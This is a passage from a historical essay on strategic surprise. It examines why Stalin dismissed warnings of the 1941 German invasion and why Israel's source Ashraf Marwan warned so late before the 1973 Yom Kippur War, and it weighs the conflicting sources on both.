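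*A Fresh Look at a Legendary Spy* (Saitō Katsuhisa, 2023) describes a collection of Sorge's telegrams that the researcher Andrey Fesyun published in Russian in 2000. On 28 December 1940 Sorge reported, without giving a date, that the Germans could occupy Soviet territory as far as a line through Kharkov, Moscow and Leningrad if the Soviet Union acted against their interests, as it had in the Baltic. In May 1941, after two military envoys came from Berlin to brief Ott, Sorge reported that 150 German divisions were ready and that Berlin expected Leningrad to fall within two months. On 30 May he reported that Berlin had told Ott to expect the invasion in the second half of June, and that Ott was 95 per cent certain of war.

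Sorge also sent a more precise date, 15 June, based on information a Colonel Scholl had brought from Berlin, but it was a week too early. His last message before the invasion, written on 20 June, said that Ott thought war inevitable and gave no date. So Sorge's best forecast was a window of about two weeks. It was correct, and he sent it more than three weeks before the attack, which was a considerable achievement. The Economist's *Carousing for the Comintern* says Sorge obtained the invasion plans, but his telegrams read like reports of conversations.

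Sorge's radio operator, Max Clausen, had lost his enthusiasm for the work and was shortening the messages before sending them. Sorge may therefore have reported details, possibly including a date for the invasion, that never reached Moscow.

Stalin and his military intelligence officers distrusted the reports that did reach them. The officers marked the December telegram "doubtful material" but still sent it to Stalin. Someone wrote on the telegram about 15 June that it belonged with "telegrams intended as provocations". The Economist attributes this note to Stalin, while a HistoryNet profile of Sorge attributes it to Sorge's superiors, which seems more likely because the note is a filing instruction. Stalin had dismissed an earlier warning as the work of "a shit" who had set himself up with factories and brothels in Japan.

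Moscow's distrust of Sorge came from Stalin's purges and had little to do with the content of his telegrams. *New Aspects of "The Case of Richard Sorge"* (Kulanov and Sharova, 2023) summarises documents that the military historian Mikhail Alekseyev published in 2017. In 1936 the deputy head of military intelligence, Artur Artuzov, had encouraged Sorge to write articles and forecasts for the German embassy, because the favours would bind him to Ott. During the purges, interrogators tortured Artuzov and his colleagues, who named almost everyone they knew as an accomplice, including Sorge. Moscow now had a confession that Sorge worked for Germany, and the closeness to the German ambassador that made him valuable also fitted the charge. His superiors came to trust him only after the invasion, when he was reporting on Japan.

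### The Berlin report of 16 June

The most direct warning came from Schulze-Boysen and Harnack. Pavel Fitin, who ran the NKGB's foreign intelligence, described its reception in memoirs he wrote in 1970. In the version translated as *Soviet Intelligence in World War II*, he recalls that an urgent message arrived from Berlin on 16 June. That night his chief, security commissar Vsevolod Merkulov, told him that Stalin wanted to see them both at 1 p.m. the next day.

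Stalin remarked to Fitin and Merkulov that Germany was apparently planning to attack, and asked what kind of man had reported it. Fitin answered that the source was a very well-informed German who worked in the Air Ministry and shared their beliefs, and that there was no reason to doubt him. Stalin said, "Disinformation! You are free to go." Fitin and Merkulov telegraphed Berlin to have the report verified, but Germany invaded before they got an answer.

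Fitin remembered the message as saying that Hitler had decided to attack on 22 June. An editor's note to the memoirs quotes the opening of the actual telegram, which says that Germany had finished all its military preparations and "you can expect a strike at any time", but gives no date. Fitin was writing twenty-nine years later, for an anniversary of his own service, and knowing the date of the invasion may have affected his memory. He may also have confused two reports, because Kotkin mentions another, dated 16 June, that predicted an attack between 22 and 25 June.

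The meeting is easier to accept than the date. The editor's note confirms that Stalin summoned the two men on 17 June, and his language that day matches what he wrote elsewhere. Kotkin's biography reproduces an intelligence report on which Stalin scrawled the same word, "disinformation", and an obscenity about the source's mother. His question to Fitin was also sensible, because without a document to examine, they could discuss little besides the source's reliability. But Fitin's answer did not persuade him, and he seems to have made up his mind before asking.

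"Finished all preparations" may also have meant less to Stalin than to Fitin. Kotkin finds that Stalin expected the Germans to need two weeks after fighting broke out to mobilise their main force, which would give the Red Army time to do the same. He did not realise that the whole German force would attack on the first day.

### The story of an ultimatum

German officials knew they could not conceal millions of men on the border, so they spread false explanations for the troops' presence. In a 2018 interview with the Hoover Institution, Kotkin described two of these stories. The first was that the troops in south-eastern Europe were going to attack British positions in the Middle East. The second was that Germany would present Stalin with a list of demands and invade only if he refused.

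The Germans suspected that the Soviet Union had an excellent spy network and used it to pass false information to Moscow. According to Kotkin's *Stalin: Waiting for Hitler* (2017), the propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels had his men spread a rumour that Hitler would demand a ninety-nine-year lease on Ukraine. Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, told British contacts known for their indiscretion that he had personally drawn up the list of demands. When the Soviet ambassador called at the German foreign ministry on 18 June, the senior official who received him had laid out a map of the Near East.

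Officials and officers in Berlin repeated such stories to one another, and Soviet agents who heard them passed them on in good faith, as Japan's ambassador in Washington had passed on Tokyo's proposals. Stalin's best sources therefore reported that war was coming but also that Germany would make demands first, which meant there might be no war.

The story that Germany would issue an ultimatum before attacking was well chosen. It explained every tank and fuel dump that Soviet observers could count. It also fitted Hitler's earlier behaviour, since he had won Austria and the Czech lands by threats. Stalin himself had presented demands to Finland in 1939 before attacking it. Most importantly, the story implied that Stalin would get notice. He expected to receive the ultimatum, bargain over it and drag out the talks until it was too late in the year to invade. Anyone who believed this could take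 the absence of a demand as a sign that the danger had not yet begun.

British officials also believed the ultimatum theory, despite having better evidence against it. Kotkin reports that many of them still believed it after they had broken the Enigma cipher and decrypted German war orders. These officials had no reason to fear or flatter Stalin, so their mistake is good evidence that the theory could persuade a reasonable person.

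Hitler may have joined in the deception himself. In *What Stalin Knew* (2005), David Murphy, a retired CIA officer, printed two secret letters from Hitler to Stalin that he had found in published Russian sources. In them Hitler says he has moved troops east to protect them from British bombing and to conceal preparations for invading Britain, and he gives his word "as a head of state" that Germany will not attack. Steury (2006), reviewing the book for the CIA's journal, says that some readers may question whether the letters are genuine but that they are difficult to dismiss out of hand. They were unknown in the West until Murphy printed them, which is a reason for caution. Even without the letters, the rumours and diplomatic manoeuvres are enough to show that Germany was deceiving Stalin. If the letters are genuine, they add a third explanation for the same troops.

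### Eighty-seven warnings and fourteen dates

By one count, which Steury cites, Stalin received eighty-seven separate and credible warnings of the invasion in 1940 and 1941, but some look weaker when examined individually. Steury accuses Murphy of accepting too readily that every apparent sign of an attack was a real one. German troop movements in July 1940 and Hitler's visit to two battleships in the Baltic in May 1941 may have had nothing to do with an invasion. Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt tried to alert Stalin, but he had no particular reason to trust either man. Britain was fighting Germany alone and would have gained enormously from a war in the east. Steury thinks such warnings only strengthened Stalin's belief in a conspiracy to drag him into war with Germany.

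Many of the warnings had also included dates, and almost all the dates had passed. Kotkin counts at least fourteen specific ones. The earliest was March 1941, in a report an agent sent in late December 1940. Others were 6 April, 20 April, 18 May, 20 May, 25 May, the beginning of June and 15 June. By the evening of 21 June, Kotkin writes, only two possibilities remained: "June 22–25" and "June 21 or 22". Each date that passed without an attack made the next warning a little easier for Stalin to ignore. In a few weeks it would be too late for Germany to start a campaign before winter, and he would be safe for another year.

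Some of these predictions may have been correct when the agents made them, because Hitler had originally ordered the army to be ready by 15 May and later put the invasion off.

Kotkin's account makes the record look slightly worse than it was, because he names two warnings but omits two of the best, whose predicted dates had not yet passed on 21 June. One was Sorge's forecast from Tokyo that Germany would attack in the second half of June. The other gave the same period and came from Prague on 17 April, more than nine weeks before the invasion. Gateway to Russia's *Did Stalin know Germany was going to attack the USSR?* traces it to a high-ranking German officer who worked under cover as an engineer at the Skoda factories and whom Soviet intelligence fully trusted. Stalin returned it with a note in red pencil calling it an English provocation. An analyst who set aside the failed dates and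 compared the remaining sources would have noticed that Prague and Tokyo agreed, although both reports may have depended on the same talk in Berlin.

### Golikov's figures

Filipp Golikov, who headed military intelligence from 1940, also gave Stalin a reassuring picture of where the German army was. He estimated that 120 to 122 of Germany's roughly 285 divisions faced the Soviet Union and that 122 to 126 faced Britain, with the rest in reserve. Kotkin's book puts the number of German divisions on the Soviet border at 154, so Golikov's estimate was short by a little over a fifth. Kotkin's essay gives a total of about 200, but that includes the divisions of Germany's allies. Sorge's figure of 150, which had reached Golikov's own service in May, was nearly right.

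The reported even split of German divisions between east and west mattered more than the number of divisions missed. Even 120 divisions would have been an enormous invading army, but an even split suggested that Hitler had not yet chosen between his two enemies, and Stalin was convinced that Germany would finish with Britain first. In fact, more than half the German army, 154 divisions, was facing the Soviet Union.

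Murphy holds that Golikov slanted his reporting on purpose. In Steury's summary, Golikov suppressed or altered intelligence that contradicted Stalin's preconceptions, and he prospered. His predecessor, Ivan Proskurov, had insisted on telling Stalin the truth, and Stalin's police shot him in October 1941. Fitin kept his post throughout the war and fell into disgrace afterwards. An ambitious officer could conclude from these careers that it was safer to tell Stalin what he wanted to hear, although three cases do not prove it and the purges also killed many people who had done so.

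Still, Golikov's slanting cannot explain much by itself, because many of the warnings reached Stalin anyway. Fitin's service did not report through Golikov, and the Berlin telegram of 16 June reached Stalin's desk within a day. The Presidential Library's *June (before June 22)* also lists reports that the NKGB and the interior ministry sent up early that June on German, Hungarian and Romanian deployments and on German troops crossing Finland. Golikov himself sent Kegel's last message to Stalin by courier on the evening of 21 June, about an hour after Kegel delivered it.

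### What fear did to the reports

Fear affected many people besides Golikov. Fitin recalls that in 1938 and 1939 Moscow called home almost all the heads of its foreign intelligence stations, and many of them fell victim to the purges. Their replacements were often new to the work and weak in foreign languages. When Fitin went to see Stalin on 17 June, he was determined to defend his agent but afraid of what would happen if Stalin disliked something he heard.

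The ambassadors had also learned caution. In London, Ivan Maisky received British information about the German build-up without knowing that it came from decrypted messages. On 21 June he wrote that he still considered an attack unlikely. In Berlin, Vladimir Dekanozov knew what the Kremlin believed and that contradicting it could be dangerous. He equivocated for months before reporting that German actions pointed to an imminent invasion. Stalin responded that Dekanozov was "not such a smart fellow".

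The generals also kept quiet out of fear. Georgy Zhukov, the chief of the general staff, later explained that anyone who told Stalin plainly that he was mistaken might be "taken to have coffee with Beria", the head of the secret police. Kotkin adds that Zhukov and the defence commissar, Semyon Timoshenko, also assumed that Stalin had better information than they did. The assumption was reasonable, because Stalin saw reports from every service and they did not. Stalin's closest colleagues mostly repeated his own view back to him, so their agreement gave him no independent reason to believe it.

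Officers at the front showed the same deference. On the night of 21 June Dmitry Pavlov, who commanded the district that included Minsk, was at a comic operetta when his staff told him that the Germans had removed the barbed wire on their side and that columns of vehicles were moving up, but he stayed to watch the show. Someone had earlier overheard him discussing a similar report on the telephone and saying that those at the top knew better.

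### Stalin's judgment or Germany's deception?

Murphy blames Stalin, arguing that he knew virtually everything for months and rejected it, according to Publishers Weekly's summary of *What Stalin Knew*. Steury doubts particular warnings but accepts the conclusion that Soviet intelligence served Stalin well and that Stalin alone was responsible for ignoring it.

Kotkin gives more weight to the state of the evidence. In his account, the reports mixed excellent intelligence with falsehoods, and when Stalin recognised a falsehood he distrusted the whole report. Stalin was therefore right to complain of disinformation, but he could not tell which parts were false, and he "labeled as 'disinformation' whatever he chose not to believe". On that last point Kotkin is close to Murphy. The contaminated evidence should have left Stalin uncertain, but he rejected the warnings of invasion and believed the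 reports of an ultimatum, although both came from the same agents and the same Berlin gossip.

In *Codeword BARBAROSSA* (1973), which Steury calls seminal, Barton Whaley argued that the Germans created this certainty by giving Stalin one clear, plausible and wrong answer. Wohlstetter had described a different problem, in which American officials could not pick out the signals from the noise. A confused leader may take precautions against several dangers, but one who is sure of the answer has no reason to, and will fit new evidence into it. This explains better than noise does why more warnings made so little difference. The German build-up on the border grew through the spring, but Stalin could expect that if Germany was planning blackmail.

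Whaley's account needs some qualification, because German officials put about more than one story, and the Middle East plan and the ultimatum did not fit together especially well. Stalin also did much to deceive himself. He reasoned that Germany had lost the First World War by fighting on two fronts and would not repeat the mistake, that it needed Soviet grain and oil, which an invasion would cut off, and that the British and Americans wanted to see him at war with Germany. All three premises were true, but the argument about two fronts was weak in 1941, as Kotkin points out, because Britain had no army on the continent. The German story succeeded because it agreed with conclusions Stalin had already reached. Fitzpatrick (2018), in *Just like that*, her review of Kotkin's biography, remarks that a man so suspicious of almost everyone was not suspicious enough of Hitler. However, Stalin was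 relying on his own estimate of Hitler's interests rather than trusting Hitler himself.

Stalin should have begun to doubt the ultimatum theory in the last week, because the Germans were avoiding every chance to present demands. They put off Molotov when he asked to visit Berlin. On 21 June the foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, left the capital so that the Soviet ambassador could not reach him. Goebbels and the senior official with the map of the Near East both noted the Soviet approaches in their diaries, and the official worried most that Stalin might spoil the plan with a generous offer. Stalin could not read the diaries, but he knew that nobody in Berlin would talk to him. By then his error is explained less by deception and more by Murphy's verdict.

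A rival theory is that Stalin was about to attack Germany himself and Hitler narrowly struck first. "Viktor Suvorov", the pen name of a former Soviet staff officer, argued this in 1985, pointing to the Soviet divisions massed close to the border, a poor position for defense. Gabriel Gorodetsky set out to refute him in *Stalin und Hitlers Angriff auf die Sowjetunion* (1989). He reads the forward deployment as a demonstration of force, meant to keep the Germans at a distance while the Red Army rebuilt. Steury doubts that many historians would consider that army ready for a great offensive. The German chief of staff, Franz Halder, did not expect one, remarking that the Soviets could not be counted on to "do us the favor of attacking".

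### Why the army stayed out of its positions

Stalin had spent a decade preparing for war. The Red Army had 5.37 million men, and about 2.7 million of them were in the west with 10,400 tanks. But the war with Finland in 1939 and 1940 had exposed its weaknesses. Most of its tanks and aircraft were out of date, and the purges had killed so many senior officers that 85 per cent of the officer corps was thirty-five or younger. Stalin wanted another year to prepare, and he thought giving Germany a pretext for war was the surest way to lose that year.

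Stalin therefore forbade Soviet aircraft to fly within six miles of the border. He let German planes photograph his airfields almost freely, partly because he hoped the Germans would see how strong he was and think again. He also believed that some German generals wanted war more than Hitler did and would use any border incident to force Hitler's hand. On 20 June the port of Riga reported that all twenty-five German ships there were preparing to leave the next day without finishing their loading or unloading. Stalin let them go, in case detaining them gave Hitler an excuse. Meanwhile the Germans were holding more than forty Soviet ships in German ports.

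The planted story hid the attack and also made precautions seem dangerous. Stalin accepted that Hitler still hoped to get what he wanted by threats, and in that case moving Soviet troops into firing positions might start a war that Stalin could otherwise avoid. Moving them would have carried almost no risk if Hitler had already decided to attack.

On 21 June Stalin began to waver. At about 2 p.m. he ordered Moscow's anti-aircraft defences to 75 per cent readiness. At 7 p.m. Kegel slipped out of the German embassy for the second time that day to report that all staff had orders to move inside the building and that everyone there expected war that night. Then Zhukov telephoned to say that a German deserter had crossed the border and warned of an attack within hours. Stalin asked whether German generals had sent the man to provoke a conflict. Timoshenko said he thought the deserter was telling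 the truth.

Timoshenko and Zhukov had brought a draft order, and they left at 10.20 that evening with Stalin's approval. The order warned of a possible surprise attack on 22 or 23 June. It told commanders to occupy the border fortifications secretly during the night, disperse and camouflage their aircraft before dawn, avoid any provocative action, and do nothing further without instructions. The Germans attacked less than five hours later, at 3.15. German advance units, many of them in Red Army uniforms, had already crossed the border and cut the lines of communication, and most of the front-line commanders never received the order.

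## Why did Israel's source beside President Sadat warn so late in 1973?

In 1973 Ashraf Marwan, who worked for the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, was a source for the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. He could bring out documents, whereas Stalin's agents had mostly reported what they overheard. Late on 5 October he told the head of the Mossad that Egypt and Syria would attack the next day. His warning reached Israel at about three in the morning, and the attack began at about two that afternoon.

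Eleven hours' warning was far too little, because Israel's leaders had counted on at least 48 hours to call up the reservists who made up two thirds of the army. Israel won the war after nineteen days of fighting but lost more than 2,500 soldiers. Israelis have argued ever since about whether Marwan warned them late because he learned the date late or because Egypt wanted the warning to come late.

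### A source in the president's office

Marwan had married a daughter of Gamal Abdel Nasser, Sadat's predecessor. Nasser disliked him, tried to prevent the marriage and then gave him a minor post in the presidential office, where others could watch him. In 1970 Marwan telephoned the Israeli embassy in London and offered to spy. After Nasser died that September, Marwan helped Sadat defeat an attempted takeover of the government, and Sadat made him an envoy to Libya and Saudi Arabia.

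Riedel's *How Israel ignored its most valuable spy* reviews a biography of Marwan by Uri Bar-Joseph, an Israeli political scientist and former intelligence analyst. By that account, Marwan gave the Mossad Egypt's complete order of battle (the list of an army's units and how they are organised) and its plans for crossing the Suez Canal. He also supplied details of Sadat's talks with Soviet leaders and current reports on Soviet arms deliveries. The Mossad paid him more than a million dollars. Saudi intelligence, which valued his influence in Cairo and did not know he worked for Israel, probably paid him even more.

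Money and resentment of Nasser explain well enough why Marwan approached the Israelis, but less well why he kept betraying Sadat, who had promoted him. Bar-Joseph thinks Marwan also enjoyed the danger and feeling important.

Zvi Zamir, the head of the Mossad, often met Marwan in person. Only the prime minister, Golda Meir, and a few people around her saw his full reports. Analysts received extracts sorted by subject, with nothing to show that they came from the same man. This protected Marwan, but it also kept the analysts from judging how reliable he was.

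### The concept

Military intelligence, known as Aman, was solely responsible for estimating whether Egypt would go to war. Its estimate rested on a belief that Israelis later called "the concept". According to the concept, Syria would not attack without Egypt, and Egypt would not attack until it had long-range aircraft that could strike Israeli air bases and Scud missiles that could threaten Israeli cities. The missiles were supposed to deter Israel from bombing deep inside Egypt. The Soviet Union had not yet supplied enough of these weapons, so Aman considered war unlikely.

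Much of the evidence for the concept came from Marwan. In an article for ICGS, an Israeli research centre, a man who served in Aman's research department from 1970 to 1990 describes what Marwan delivered. In 1971 Marwan reported a plan for a broad offensive across the canal to the Gidi and Mitla passes, deep in the Sinai peninsula. He also supplied records of meetings in Cairo and with Soviet leaders, which showed that Egypt's leaders thought they could not fight without MiG-23 aircraft and Scuds. The Aman veteran believes that Marwan was working for Egypt. Bar-Joseph believes the opposite but agrees about the origin of the concept. Egypt Independent quotes him as writing that analysts developed it "largely on the basis of information Marwan had given them".

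Aman therefore had much better grounds for the concept than Stalin had for expecting an ultimatum. The documents were genuine, and each year that passed without a war seemed to confirm them. American analysts, who received some of Marwan's reports with the source concealed, reached the same conclusion and still thought war unlikely two days before the attack.

But records from 1971 could show only what Egypt's leaders thought that year. According to *Eyes Wide Open* (Asher, 2015), Sadat began to change the plans in late October 1972. The Egyptian army would now cross the canal, seize a narrow strip on the eastern bank and hold it, and Sadat would use the crisis to start negotiations over the rest of Sinai. Ground-based anti-aircraft missiles could protect a strip that narrow from the Israeli air force, so Egypt no longer needed the long-range aircraft. Aman kept watching for the delivery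 of weapons that Sadat had decided to do without.

### Did anyone report the change of plan?

Riedel, following Bar-Joseph, says that Marwan reported in 1972 that Sadat saw no way forward through diplomacy and was planning a limited war. Zamir said the same in his memoirs, adding that the Mossad passed the report to Aman, which ignored it. Eli Zeira, who headed Aman in 1973, denied ever receiving such information.

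Asher, whose doctoral thesis was on Egypt's strategy for the war, rejects Zamir's claim. He says that, to the best of his knowledge, neither Marwan nor anyone in the Mossad gave the army or the government "exact information" about the new plans before the war. Colonel Yaakov Rosenfeld, who ran the military desk in Aman's Egyptian branch, also said that the branch did not know of the limited plan in advance, according to ICGS.

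The two sides may be describing different things, since Marwan could have reported that Sadat wanted a limited war without delivering the military plan for it. An analyst who had a full set of documents for the old plan and only a spoken remark about the new one would naturally have trusted the documents. This explanation would fit Asher's careful wording and Rosenfeld's memory, though Aman would still be at fault for not asking what the remark meant. A dated report from the end of 1972 would settle the matter, but ICGS finds the Mossad's own book about the period vague on this point.

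### The alarms of December and May

Marwan had warned of war twice before October 1973, in December 1972 and the following spring, according to the historian Abraham Rabinovich. Egypt did not attack either time. In the spring, Zeira had been almost alone among the senior commanders in insisting that it would not.

Zamir later accepted some of the blame for the spring alarm. *40 Years Later* (Opall-Rome, 2013) reports a public debate in Tel Aviv where he and Zeira appeared together for the first time since the war. Zamir said that he had warned of an attack in May 1973 based on information about Egypt's intention, without a definite date, and that this "was my mistake". The government had responded by calling up part of the reserves. The alarm was expensive and did lasting damage to Marwan's reputation. Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, stopped putting much faith in Marwan's reports, and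 Zeira's prestige rose.

Zamir's remark implies that Sadat meant to fight and that only the timing was wrong. The critics are more suspicious. ICGS says that between June 1972 and July 1973 Marwan reported one date after another, always by word of mouth and without documents. In mid-September he reported that Sadat and the Syrian president, Hafez Assad, had agreed to attack together at the end of 1973. He was right about the alliance, but the date was off by about three months.

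### King Hussein's visit

Israel also had warnings from other sources. On 25 September King Hussein of Jordan flew secretly to Israel by helicopter and told Meir at the Mossad's headquarters that war was coming. Rabinovich counts eleven warnings in the month before the war, and ICGS, citing the Mossad's book, notes that some Mossad agents had said it would come in October.

Hussein's warning changed little. The day before he arrived, Zamir had told the general staff that the Mossad did not expect war soon, so it was hardly more alarmed than Aman then. The former analyst in ICGS argues that the Israelis discounted the king's warning because Marwan, their best agent, had predicted war at the end of the year. That is plausible, but Aman's concept, that Syria would not fight without Egypt and that Egypt was not ready, would have counted against Hussein anyway.

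Zeira also attributed the troops massing on both borders to an Egyptian exercise or Egyptian fear of an Israeli attack. He told aides who wanted to mobilise that intelligence's job was to "safeguard the nation's nerves".

### Wiretaps that nobody had switched on

Some of Israel's leaders stayed calm because they thought they had a better source than any agent, which they called the "special means of collection". Israel has never officially said what it was. The Wilson Quarterly's *Why did Israel fail to anticipate the Yom Kippur War?* (2014) summarises an article in which Bar-Joseph cites a source describing it as battery-operated devices that Israel had attached to telephone and cable lines buried in the sand outside Cairo. The devices reportedly picked up calls and cables, and could also transmit conversations from the rooms where the telephones and telex machines stood.

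A few months before the war, one of the devices fell into Egyptian hands by accident. Israeli officials feared losing the others, so they restricted their use and gave Zeira alone the authority to turn them on. When the Egyptian army began its exercise on 1 October, several officers begged him to turn them on, fearing that the exercise was cover for an attack, as Soviet exercises had been before the invasion of Czechoslovakia. Zeira refused until the morning of 6 October.

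Dayan and David Elazar, the army's chief of staff, believed throughout that week that the devices were on and had picked up nothing alarming. Rabinovich says Zeira told them so when they asked. The Wilson Quarterly says only that Zeira never told them the devices were off and may have deceived them. The truth came out only when the Agranat Commission, the state inquiry set up after the war, questioned those involved.

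The wiretaps would have been silent whether or not Egypt was about to attack, yet their silence reassured two of the most powerful men in Israel. Nobody can say how much the wiretaps would have picked up if they had been on. Sadat was hiding the date of the attack even from his own ministers, but the commanders of the five divisions preparing to cross the canal must have discussed a good deal by telephone.

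### Sadat keeps the date to himself

Israel State Archives' *The fateful telegram to Yisrael Lior* translates the Mossad's full report to Meir's military secretary on Marwan's meeting with Zamir. In it, Marwan describes how Sadat kept the date of the attack secret. Sadat decided on 25 September to attack on 6 October, choosing a Jewish holiday, and told nobody the date. He informed his National Security Council on 29 September that he would soon break the ceasefire, and told his war council much the same the next day, but gave neither a date. On 2 October he gave the date to his war minister, Ahmed Ismail, and ordered him to inform the Syrians. Ismail flew to Damascus the next day.

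If this chronology is right, no agent in Cairo could have reported the date of the attack before 25 September, because no date had been set, and for the next week an agent could have learned it only from Sadat. The first of the six conditions, that the plan must exist, was therefore not met for the date until eleven days before the attack. But the chronology comes from Marwan himself, so it can't be used to prove that he was honest.

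It also does not explain why Marwan did not report the council meetings of 29 and 30 September until 5 October, since they were important news even without a date for the attack. The telegram does not record when he heard about them.

### From Tripoli to London

Marwan was out of Egypt for most of the final days before the war. Egypt Independent, drawing on Bar-Joseph's book, says he travelled to Libya on 2 October to tell its leader that Egypt intended to go to war soon. Two days later, it says, he went on to Paris and telephoned his Mossad handler.

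According to Bar-Joseph, Marwan made that call after hearing from an acquaintance that Egypt's national airline was moving its planes to Libya. Egypt's war plan required this step before the attack, so that the planes would not be caught on the ground in Cairo. Marwan recognised it and contacted the Mossad at once.

According to the telegram's tenth item, however, Marwan himself travelled to Libya on 3 October to arrange for the airliners to go to Benghazi and for Egyptian ships to go to Tobruk. If so, he did not need an acquaintance to tell him about these moves, and he knew a day or more before he called that Egypt was carrying out a step from its war plan. The delay is still not damning, since he could hardly telephone the Mossad while on an official mission in Libya. But Marwan looks slower to warn in the telegram's account than in Bar-Joseph's.

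Marwan called on the night of Thursday 4 October, at about half past ten according to ICGS. He asked to see Zamir urgently and used a code word for war. Ynet's *Tales of an angel*, which describes the Mossad's 2023 book, gives the word as "chemicals", while Rabinovich gives it as "radish". The message reached Zamir at 2.30 in the morning. Rabinovich dates this to 3 October, but he also says Zamir flew out for a meeting the same day, a Friday, and that Friday was the 5th.

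The Mossad had a coded warning of war more than 39 hours before the attack, close to the 48 hours that Israel's leaders had counted on. But it did not have a date, and nobody could ask Marwan for one before the meeting because he had always refused to carry a communications device.

While Zamir was getting ready to leave, Zeira telephoned to say that the Soviet Union was flying the families of its advisers out of Egypt and Syria in an emergency airlift. This worried Zeira, since neither an exercise nor fear of Israel explained it well. Even so, at a general staff meeting later that Friday, he put the chance of a joint attack at "lower than low", according to transcripts described in Gross's *‘Odds of war lower than low’*.

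At 5 p.m. a duty officer received an intercepted message saying that the Soviets were leaving because a war on two fronts was about to begin. He called Zeira, who told him not to distribute it until Zamir had reported from London. Elazar was working late one floor up, waiting for a reason to mobilise. He later said he would have done so immediately if he had seen the message. Israel lost about ten hours because of Zeira's decision.

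### The meeting and the telephone call

Zamir met Marwan in a London apartment late that evening. Marwan put the chance of an attack the next day at "99 percent", allowing for the possibility that Sadat would change his mind at the last moment. He said the attack would come "towards evening" on both fronts at once. The Egyptians would open with artillery and air strikes, build five or six bridges, some of them as diversions, and advance about ten kilometres without trying at first to reach the passes. He also said that Egypt's new medium-range missiles were not yet operational and would not be used. The limited advance and the attack without the missiles both directly contradicted the concept.

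Zamir asked about an earlier report that a large Egyptian exercise might turn into a war. Marwan answered that this was exactly what was happening. He added that Israel's calm puzzled the Egyptians, who could not decide whether the Israelis were confident or did not understand what was going on.

Zamir had to decide how strongly to word the warning, knowing that Marwan had been wrong twice and that mobilising might itself start a war. Rabinovich says that Zamir chose to leave out the earlier false alarms because the signs this time were too strong. The embassy had closed for Yom Kippur, the Jewish day of atonement, so Zamir could not encipher the message and had to use an open telephone line. The operator had trouble getting through and told him that it was a holiday in Israel. Zamir then dictated the warning as news of a business deal that the parties would conclude "before dark" on terms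 already known.

Israel State Archives' *The Yom Kippur War October 1973* records that Yisrael Lior, the military secretary, woke Meir with a call at 3.50 a.m. The detailed telegram followed a few hours later. In the 2013 debate Zamir complained that the military secretary had held a message of his for ten hours before telling Meir. Lior's call shows that he did not hold the London warning that long, so Zamir may have been thinking of an earlier message.

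### What eleven hours were worth

Meir ordered a call-up of reserves that morning, but accounts differ on when it began. Bar-Joseph says it began about four hours before the fighting. In an interview on the Egyptian news site Masrawy (الظنيني, 2026, *الوكيل الأسبق لـ المخابرات*), Mohamed Rashad, a former deputy head of Egyptian intelligence, says it began at 6 a.m. He says the first wave needed eight hours, which would have ended at 2 p.m., just as Egypt attacked. On either account, few reservists can have reached the front before then.

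The attack came about four hours earlier than the Israelis expected. According to Bar-Joseph, Assad wanted to start at dawn and Sadat at dusk, and they compromised on 2 p.m. without Marwan's knowledge. They may have settled this during the war minister's visit to Damascus on 3 October, when Marwan was in Libya.

At the canal, about 450 Israeli soldiers in the forts of the Bar-Lev Line faced 100,000 Egyptians. On the Golan Heights, which Israel had captured from Syria in 1967, the Syrians outnumbered the defenders by eight to one. The warning helped much more on the Golan. Bar-Joseph says that the northern commander took that morning's orders seriously, while the commander in Sinai did not, because Zeira had told him that he still did not believe Sadat would fight a limited war. In The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's Egyptian spy*, Bar-Joseph argues that without Marwan the Golan would have fallen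 on the second day. Nobody can test that claim, but the Syrians came close enough to taking the Golan to make it credible. Rashad agrees that troops mobilised because of Marwan's warning later fought in the counterattack against the Egyptians.

Marwan told Zamir that the Egyptian command might call off the attack if Israel announced on the radio and in the press that it knew the plan. Zamir passed on the suggestion and recommended considering it, but the government did not take it up.

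The Agranat Commission placed most of the blame on Aman, for its "persistent adherence" to the concept. Elazar and Zeira both lost their posts. Aman's monopoly on national estimates had meant that one man's opinion could settle the question of war for the whole government. The commission recommended ending it by building up analysis in the Mossad and the foreign ministry and giving the prime minister her own intelligence adviser. Zeira has said in his defence that he inherited the concept, and that Dayan knew by the end that war was likely and could have called up the reserves himself.

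### Did Egypt control Marwan?

In a 1993 book, Zeira blamed the surprise on a double agent who had deceived the Mossad. He did not name Marwan but left clues. Ahron Bregman, an Israeli historian in London, worked out the name and confirmed it to an Egyptian newspaper in 2002. In 2007 a retired judge ruled that Zeira was responsible for exposing Marwan. Two weeks later Marwan fell to his death from the balcony of his London flat, and nobody has established whether he jumped or someone pushed him.

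The phrase "double agent" covers several claims about Marwan. Zeira argued that he was the most important part of an Egyptian deception. The ICGS article allows that he may have begun as a genuine spy and changed sides later, or that Egyptian intelligence sometimes used him without his knowledge. Bregman, who came to know him, now thinks that Marwan served mainly himself and decided only at the last moment that he was an Egyptian. Shlomo Gazit, who took over Aman after the war, told The Jerusalem Post that he was "fifty-five percent" sure.

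Each side has facts that fit its case badly.

| Awkward fact | Who must explain it | Their explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Marwan gave Israel Egypt's real order of battle and war plans | Those who think Egypt ran him | Egypt gave away far more truth than usual to make him believable |
| He warned Israel the night before the attack | Those who think Egypt ran him | Egypt believed Israel needed several days to ready its reserves, so the warning cost little and saved his reputation |
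| In mid-September he gave the date as the end of 1973 | Those who think he spied for Israel | Sadat did not choose 6 October until 25 September |
| He sent nothing from mid-September to 4 October | Those who think he spied for Israel | Sadat hid the date, and Marwan was abroad when the order went out |
| He said the attack would come at dusk | Those who think he spied for Israel | Sadat and Assad changed the hour without his knowledge |
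| Egypt gave him a hero's funeral | Those who think he spied for Israel | Egypt wanted to avoid admitting that Nasser's son-in-law was a traitor |

They also disagree about a meeting in August 1973, when Sadat told King Faisal of Saudi Arabia that he was going to war. Marwan was the only other person in the room. Zeira said the Mossad never received a report of the meeting, and used this as evidence against Marwan. Riedel, again following Bar-Joseph, says that Marwan told Zamir that same month about the meeting and Faisal's promise of an oil embargo. The Mossad's files would presumably show which account is true.

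The most recent evidence against Marwan comes from a September 2025 investigation by the journalist Ronen Bergman in the newspaper *Yedioth Ahronoth*, which draws on unpublished intelligence files. According to Ynet's summary, *Egypt praises 1973 Yom Kippur war spy after Israeli report reignites espionage*, Marwan took part from late August in the meetings at which Sadat and Assad fixed the date of 6 October, and then gave the Mossad false dates and assurances that there would be no war. The investigation also quotes remarks by Gazit, released after his death, in which he sounds much surer than fifty-five per cent and calls Marwan the "central cog" of the Egyptian plan. The Mossad called the findings baseless.

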